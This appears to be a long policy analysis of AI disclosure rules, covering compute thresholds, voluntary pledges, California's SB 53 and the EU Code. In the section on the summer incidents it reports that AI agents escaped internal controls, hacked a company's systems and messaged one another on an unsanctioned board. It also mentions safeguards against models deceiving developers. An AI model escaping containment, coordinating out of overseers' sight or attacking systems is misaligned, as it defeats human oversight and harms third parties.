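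His objection is much weaker if the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests. A start-up that earns $50 million and spends $60 million on research would then be exempt, no matter how large its models were. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but Baker Botts's description of the draft attributes the revenue and spending tests only to the framework.

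Anthropic's most detailed public defence of the draft didn't deal with this point. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, listed four main criticisms of the draft, none of them about the compute threshold. They concerned state laws, the power to block a model, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the list.

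Sacks's argument is stronger as a claim about what will happen "eventually". As ordinary software companies add AI to their products, more of them will earn $500 million a year from it, and $14 million is a small expense for a company of that size. The compute threshold would then exclude hardly any company that wanted to train its own model. A yearly review could correct this, but the draft may not include a strong one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the draft's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent".

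Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce that problem but would miss efficient models from the largest companies. Those companies are the most likely to train something dangerous with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because they have the best methods and the largest models to distil from. A threshold of 10^25 seems the better choice for a disclosure law with a firm test of company size, while 10^26 is easier to defend if the law has no such test.

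### Four developers under three triggers

Suppose the largest existing model took 10^27 FLOP to train. A relative threshold of one-tenth would then be 10^26 FLOP, the same as the current threshold in the American state laws. The table applies this relative threshold to four invented companies, alongside a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the combined test in Anthropic's framework.

| Developer | Largest run | AI revenue a year | AI research spending a year | Above 10^25 | At least a tenth of the largest run | Anthropic's combined test |
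|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with no product | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | $600 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Software company | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $400 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $60 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

The plain threshold covers everyone, including the start-up Sacks is worried about. The relative threshold picks out the two companies with the largest models, regardless of their finances. The combined test exempts the new laboratory, whose model is five times the size of the software company's, because it has no revenue and spends less than $1 billion. This exemption is a serious mistake for run notification, since a laboratory without a product publishes no release documents. Lawmakers could correct it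 by requiring a notice from anyone who trains above 10^26, whatever their revenue, and keeping the combined test for the more expensive duties.

Now suppose the start-up cancels its own large run and instead uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to distil the leading laboratory's model into a small one. None of the three triggers would apply, even if the small model kept most of the large one's dangerous skills. The government might learn from the leading laboratory's disclosures that such a model was possible, but nobody would have to report that the start-up had trained one.

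## Have AI companies kept their voluntary disclosure promises?

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have signed several voluntary pledges to be more open about their models. They have kept some of these promises, mostly the ones that were easy to keep. Outsiders can check only part of the record, because most pledges didn't require companies to show what they had done.

### The White House commitments of 2023

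In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple had signed as well.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. News reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

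The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 1 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 |
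| Share information about risks | 53% | 2 |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% | 2 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protect model weights (the parameters) from theft | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues' text gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero for protecting weights, while their tables give it full marks. On either figure, this is the weakest commitment.

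The top score, for marking audio and image content, is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Leaving this commitment out would lower the overall average from 53% to about 47%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, by 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The researchers had no scores from before the pledge, so they couldn't tell whether signing changed what the companies did.

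### What a score of zero means

The scoring counts unpublished compliance as no compliance. This is a serious limitation, because only one of the eight commitments promised public reports. A company might have strict defences against theft by its own staff and publish nothing about them, since the details could help a thief. The average score is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of how far the companies complied, provided that their documents are accurate.

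One earlier check partly avoided this problem. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment, and six replied. She also found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting than on testing and marking content. She relied on the companies' own brief answers, but her findings suggest that missing web pages don't explain all of the low scores.

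The public-reporting commitment is the best test of whether companies keep disclosure promises, because failing to publish a promised document breaks the commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and all but Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise a model's abilities and warn customers against misuse, but much less reason to publish worrying test results. The commitment also allowed them to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, so a company that published no results could claim to have kept it.

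Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Other companies had probably answered the Commerce Department's mandatory survey under Executive Order 14110, but they couldn't earn the point that way because their answers were secret.

The commitments also had unusual thresholds. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. On a strict reading of the July text, a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had promised nothing about them. Wang and colleagues still scored each company's main model, so some of the zeros may not be broken promises.

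### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check because companies promised a specific document by a specific date. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set out which levels of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't stay below those levels. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the details were due before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

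In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts 16 original signatories, four that joined later and 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that still had no framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

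If IBM and Samsung count as having submitted something, 14 of the 20 companies (70%) participated. At most 12 (60%) complied, and the number may be lower because METR's total includes any frameworks that came late. At most ten of the original 16 signatories met the deadline in full.

Twelve companies publishing frameworks is a decent result for a pledge without penalties, and they include most of the developers with the largest models. But the frameworks aren't necessarily strict. Several companies published theirs in the week of the deadline, and some of those documents let the company relax its limits if its rivals were less careful.

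### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected reports on how companies follow the code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had promised to report at the launch. Seven are Japanese and six are American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta and xAI aren't on the list.

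The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations in the first round, more than had promised at the launch to file. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says companies have to report every year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the reports but doesn't certify them, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing on the OECD's website isn't an endorsement.

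The filings describe a company's general practices, such as how it identifies and manages risks, so a company can answer in full without mentioning any particular training run. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university, relays recommendations for fixing the first round's problems in later rounds. They include more structured guidance, to make reports easier to compare, and a clearer distinction between what a company intends and what it has done.

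In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a shorter version of its reporting framework to attract small and medium-sized companies, and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The pledges don't guarantee reports, and growth in the number of small participants is weak evidence of whether the largest developers are becoming more open. The next test is how many reports arrived by 1 September 2026, the cut-off for the next review in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

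### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open AI companies are, whether or not they have promised anything. Academic researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. Developers can contest their scores before publication. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the best developer in the first edition, in October 2023, scored 54 out of 100.

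| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40 |

Neither the rise nor the fall reliably measures how companies' behaviour changed. For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents. For the second, they asked developers to submit the information themselves, and each developer disclosed, on average, answers to about 17 questions that had not been public before. These disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise. They are also encouraging, since they suggest that some information stays secret only because nobody has asked for it in a standard form.

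*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) treats the 18-point fall as a real deterioration. But the 2025 edition added questions about how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A harder test and a different group of companies could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. Separating these effects would require comparing the same companies on the questions that both editions share. Until someone publishes that comparison, the safest conclusion is that openness was still low in 2025 and that the improvement of 2024 didn't carry over to the new questions and companies.

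The five Frontier Model Forum members scored in the 2025 edition of the Index ranked in the middle, although the Forum's members scored highest on the White House commitments. The difference is probably due to what each exercise rewards. Large companies have safety teams, partnerships and testing programmes, which earned points on the White House questions. The Index also covers data and compute, which those companies guard closely. Its researchers suggest that big developers try to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

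### Who still publishes training compute?

The gap between these two kinds of openness is clearest for training compute. None of the 30 questions drawn from the White House commitments is about compute, so a company could score 100% without revealing the size of any training run.

Leading developers used to publish how much compute they used to train their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the figure as 3.14 × 10^23 operations. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training compute, along with the model's size and data, citing competition and safety. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers earned 17% of the points for labour and compute. Two years later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* still listed training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

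The main exceptions are developers that release their models' parameters. Meta stated that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek published enough about V3, the model on which it built R1, for anyone to estimate the figure. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Developers of closed models, who keep the parameters private, usually don't publish these details. As of October 2026, no developer appeared to have published the training compute of a closed frontier model released that year, and Epoch AI appeared to have published no estimate for one. The lack of figures affects policy as well as research. When David Sacks argued that autumn that leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOP, there was no developer's figure to check this against.

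Companies may withhold their training compute because publishing it would give rivals some idea of how efficient their methods are. But the voluntary codes haven't made it normal for developers to disclose even that a model's training used more than 10^26 operations.

### Government testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for disclosure to the government, with a threshold based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that federal agencies run classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and that a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, the outside organisations that get it early.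 An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Like the proposed American AI Security Act, the scheme gives officials a working model to test, so it can't replace notification of training runs. Also, a developer that plans to keep a model for its own staff has no release date to count back from.

Both the rules and the tests are secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House showed its framework for testing AI models to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September,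 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some companies were already cooperating before the framework existed. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI worked with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini names these models but gives no test results. Outsiders can't calculate a participation rate because the list of covered models isn't public.

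It's also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. TechTarget questions whether companies that sell to federal agencies, or hope to, can decline. After the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models in June, other developers could reasonably conclude that granting early access was safer. If so, high participation would be weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works without a threat.

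### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which scored well on those commitments, did not sign the accord.

The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
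- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The reports go to the company's directors. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the audits or send them to the government, so the Accord is mainly a pledge about internal management. It also has no compute threshold. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but does not specify which models count as frontier.

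National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. The companies haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Illinois sets stricter rules on independence and publication for the audits it requires.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to do three things by the end of the year: form the internal team, hire an auditor, and announce how they plan to introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. As of early December, none of these deadlines has passed, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have kept their word. Outsiders should be able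 to check whether an auditor has been hired, but probably won't learn what the auditor finds.

### The case for voluntary codes

The best argument for voluntary codes is speed. Companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110 and more than two years before California passed SB 53. Most of the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were published before any American state required one. A code that gets 12 of 20 companies to publish something is better than a bill that never passes, and Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI.

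Voluntary codes can also cover companies in different countries. The Seoul signatories include companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which no single legislature could have covered. This advantage has been only partly realised. Naver in South Korea, G42 in the Emirates and Cohere in Canada published frameworks, but six signatories had not done so by December 2025. Five of those six were based outside the United States, including three in China.

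Supporters also value flexibility. A law that lists every technical safeguard may be out of date by the time it takes effect, whereas companies can revise a code in weeks. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes this argument for the Accord and adds that public promises may be enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break them. But a promise as loose as "robust" internal controls would be hard to enforce, because a company could defend almost any system as robust.

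Loose wording in the 2023 commitments has already led to disagreement about what they required. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing documents about its models, while Wang and colleagues thought it required sharing something beyond what was already public. They recommend more precise commitments, and suggest that each signatory publish a report, six months after signing, on what it has done about every promise. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. Such reports would take companies very little effort and would make a code much easier to judge.

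Finally, codes can establish norms that later become law. A few companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, the Seoul commitments spread the practice, and California then required large developers to publish them. The Accord itself acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense. Some supporters of such codes never expected them to be enough on their own. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would need formal regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger (2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*) that the Biden administration followed them with an executive order for the same reason.

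Laws can also shape voluntary commitments. Illinois required outside audits in July 2026, and the Accord adopted a weaker version in September. Lawmakers can copy a norm only if it already exists. By 2025 most large developers had a safety framework, so a law requiring one changed little for them and met less resistance than a new demand would have. No voluntary code had made it normal to publish training compute, and the state laws don't require it.

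## How have the binding AI disclosure rules worked so far?

The largest AI developers have mostly published the documents that binding rules require, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the companies follow them. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to penalise breaches of the AI Act that August. No penalty under either law seems to have become public by early December.

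### What companies published in California

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. California has no public list of the companies the law covers, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate, but these five are obvious candidates and all have frameworks.

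Anthropic and OpenAI now have two frameworks each. Anthropic introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's new document as designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to TensorFeed, a small AI news site, Anthropic said its older policy would remain voluntary and the new one was for complying with SB 53.

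This split may weaken the law. The law firm Davis Polk points out that a developer must follow the practices in its published framework, so each practice it includes adds legal risk. A company with two documents can put cautious commitments in the framework and more ambitious promises in the other document, where breaking them is less likely to breach SB 53. It still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it is discussing.

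The expert panel found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. On this part of the Index, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel found no procedure at xAI linking the decision to release a model to whether it had crossed a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but any reader can check whether a procedure is missing.

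### Changes that readers can't see

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's explanation of a revision identified every material change. The explanations missed 64% of the changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a looser one that gives credit for mentioning the subject without saying what changed.

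Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were also less open about these changes, leaving 70% of the weakenings unidentified on the strict standard, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

An honest justification can still leave all this out. For example, a company could explain that the science of testing has advanced without mentioning that it no longer promises to use outside testers. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each change. Anthropic comes closest to doing this by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes to that document. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

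These figures don't measure how often companies broke the law, because the sample includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect and the law doesn't define a material modification. The coding also relied on a model from Anthropic's Claude family. The study's author reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and there was no second human coder. The exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate, but the main finding is plausible because companies have little reason to advertise promises they have dropped.

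Companies can comply with another California law, AB 2013, without telling readers much. The law took effect on the same day as SB 53 and requires developers of public generative AI systems to summarise their training data, whatever the model's size. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures. OpenAI's short document includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, YouTube and Gemini.

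AB 2013 lists 12 categories of information but requires only a "high-level summary", and Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that neither the statute nor official guidance specifies how much detail the summary needs. A requirement to publish one number, such as training compute, would be much harder to satisfy with a vague answer.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group interpreted the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that risk level to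 protect against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. It found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and noted that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It also said the model had shown no such autonomy in testing, but concedes that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

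The dispute shows one way the law works. A small group compared two public documents, found an apparent contradiction and got a detailed answer within days. The dispute also shows how much freedom a company has when it writes the rule, interprets it and runs the tests. OpenAI's explanation was arguably a material modification, which needs a published justification, if it changed what the framework required, but OpenAI had to do nothing more if it only clarified the wording. Even before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

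Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action seems to have followed. Outsiders can't tell whether the office is still investigating or has accepted OpenAI's reading.

Employees could settle some of these disputes because they can see the tests. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

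### Were the summer incidents reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A regulator would want to know about events like these, but SB 53 may not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report them.

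An event counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic damage or deception by a model. No death, injury or catastrophic damage was reported in the summer incidents, but deception can count without them, and OpenAI's case might qualify. The law makes an exception for deception that a test is meant to provoke, but this may not apply because the agents were in a cybersecurity test designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR, which investigated the attack in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. That looks like evasion of controls, though a lawyer could argue that evading a control isn't the same as deceiving the developer. The case for a duty to report seems weaker for Anthropic, whose models reached real targets because the tests were misconfigured.

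If OpenAI did have to report, the deadline is also uncertain. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A 15-day deadline counted from then would fall on 4 August. But SB 53 doesn't define when a company "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers to write their own definition. In February, the state's emergency office had still not released its official reporting system and was only giving out contact details.

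Because these reports are confidential, the public doesn't know whether either company filed one. The office must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The public learned about the July attack because Hugging Face disclosed it and because OpenAI and outside investigators later published reports that SB 53 didn't require.

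Other laws don't close the gap. CNA says public companies must disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, and that state breach laws apply when certain personal data is exposed. If alarming behaviour in a test causes no such harm, the company may have no clear duty to tell anyone. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack, but its main power here is to punish unfair or deceptive business practices.

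*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and government bodies check the claims. The report concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support this conclusion. A near miss gives officials time to act, but a definition that mostly requires deaths or injuries excludes most near misses.

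### The European record

Most large Western developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The notable exception is Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Commission has warned that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

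The Code fills in duties that the Act leaves general. The safety chapter adds a written framework, which the company must send to the AI Office, and a detailed report on each model around the time of its release. Where the Act requires reports of serious incidents only "without undue delay", the Code sets a deadline for the first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
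- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The five-day rule applies even if no one is hurt, and on this point the Code is much better designed than SB 53. If the models that attacked Hugging Face fell under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to inform the AI Office by 25 July, counting from the day it identified the agents as its own.

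The Code gives the public less information, however. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but have to publish summaries only if doing so helps assess or reduce risks. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it and ranked it last of the nine companies. This doesn't prove a breach, because Mistral may have sent the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

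Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It had issued no public fines after four months, but that is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because it must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and it can request information without announcing it. xAI would be an obvious early test because it signed the safety chapter and, if the panel's criticism of its framework is right, the AI Office has good reason to ask how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

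### The same developers before and after

The table compares four developers around the time SB 53 took effect. The grades are the Future of Life Institute's overall marks.

| Developer | Framework before SB 53 | Framework by mid-2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | The same policy with a weaker pledge to pause, plus a compliance framework | C+ | C+ |
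| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | The same framework, plus a Frontier Governance Framework | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | An updated version that also covers internal use | C | C |
| xAI | Its own risk framework | A fuller version, with no account of the changes | D | F |

The grades cover much more than disclosure. The summer edition added two indicators to the previous 35, one on military use and one on how companies handle serious incidents, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company disclosed less.

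SB 53 changed little about the safety reports that developers publish when they release models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already publishing safety evaluations by the end of 2024. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report but published one the next month, before SB 53 had passed. The law did add a requirement that large developers publish their safety results no later than the release of a new frontier model.

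The law probably changed most on internal-use risk, because large developers must now send California regular summaries of their assessments of it. Earlier voluntary codes had nothing similar on a fixed schedule. But the public can't read the summaries, and no outsider has to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks, but argues that it has little incentive to, because the written record could later expose a misleading claim. That seems a bit optimistic, since the record exposes a false claim only if someone later obtains evidence to compare with it, and most of that evidence stays inside the company.

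**Training compute** didn't become more public, which is unsurprising, since neither law requires developers to publish it.

Even the changes that did happen are hard to attribute to the law. All five American developers in the Index were already on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies. The companies also knew the rules were coming, because the EU's Code and SB 53 were both finished in 2025. A framework written that winter may have been a response to either, or to the promises companies had made in Seoul. The models also became more dangerous in 2026, which gave companies reasons to test and report more regardless of what the law required.

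Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three Chinese companies in the Index, offer a rough comparison. None had a published framework in June 2026, although Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, had promised one in Seoul. But the American companies had published theirs before SB 53 required them to, so the law has probably done more to preserve the practice than to create it.

Meta is the company that the binding rules most plausibly influenced. It refused the voluntary Code but then published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and its overall grade rose from D to D+. The timing is consistent with a response to binding rules, but one company's small improvement is weak evidence.

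SB 53 may also have encouraged companies to weaken their safety pledges. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some cited competition, which is probably the main reason. But SB 53 also makes a bold promise riskier than a vague one, and it lets a company replace its promise if it publishes a justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should instead require reasonable safeguards and let agencies set formal standards. That would limit how far a company could weaken its promises, but officials would need enough expertise to judge what is reasonable.

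### Free speech and trade secrets

At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training-data law, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. xAI feared giving rivals a "roadmap" to its methods. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. OpenAI and Google disclosed so little under the same law that the trade-secret argument looks overstated, though it would be stronger if California insisted on more detail.

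The outcome of a similar challenge to SB 53 would depend on which duty a company contested. American courts usually let governments require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about what they sell. A model's release date and supported languages clearly qualify, and a compute figure probably would too. Courts give opinions more protection. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

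A company could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a disputed subject. California could reply that SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are product hazards, and that each company chooses its own methods and words. California's argument seems stronger, but the framework and risk summaries are clearly more open to challenge than the basic facts in a transparency report.

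The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* notes that people use AI in many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects, and raises the wider worry that officials with vague powers could punish a company whose models they consider politically biased. This worry is a good reason to define an agency's powers narrowly, but it applies much more to a power to withdraw models from sale than to a fixed duty to publish a document.

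The Justice Department's task force, which Trump created in December 2025, could bring its own cases. His order lists two specific grounds for suing states, which are that a law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal rules override it. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as a leading target in Washington from the moment Governor Newsom signed it. But in August 2026, KPMG (2026) still described challenges to state AI laws as only a possibility.

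The commerce argument looks weak against SB 53 because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. No federal statute sets disclosure duties for frontier models, which weakens the argument from existing federal rules. A free speech claim is therefore probably the task force's best option.

### The cost of complying

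Critics have complained about costs more often than they have measured them. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation". Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, welcomed some of SB 53's transparency but objected to states regulating AI models one by one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta has similarly warned that conflicting state laws would hinder innovation. None of these objections includes a figure for what disclosure costs frontier developers, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* leaves the cost of reporting to future research.

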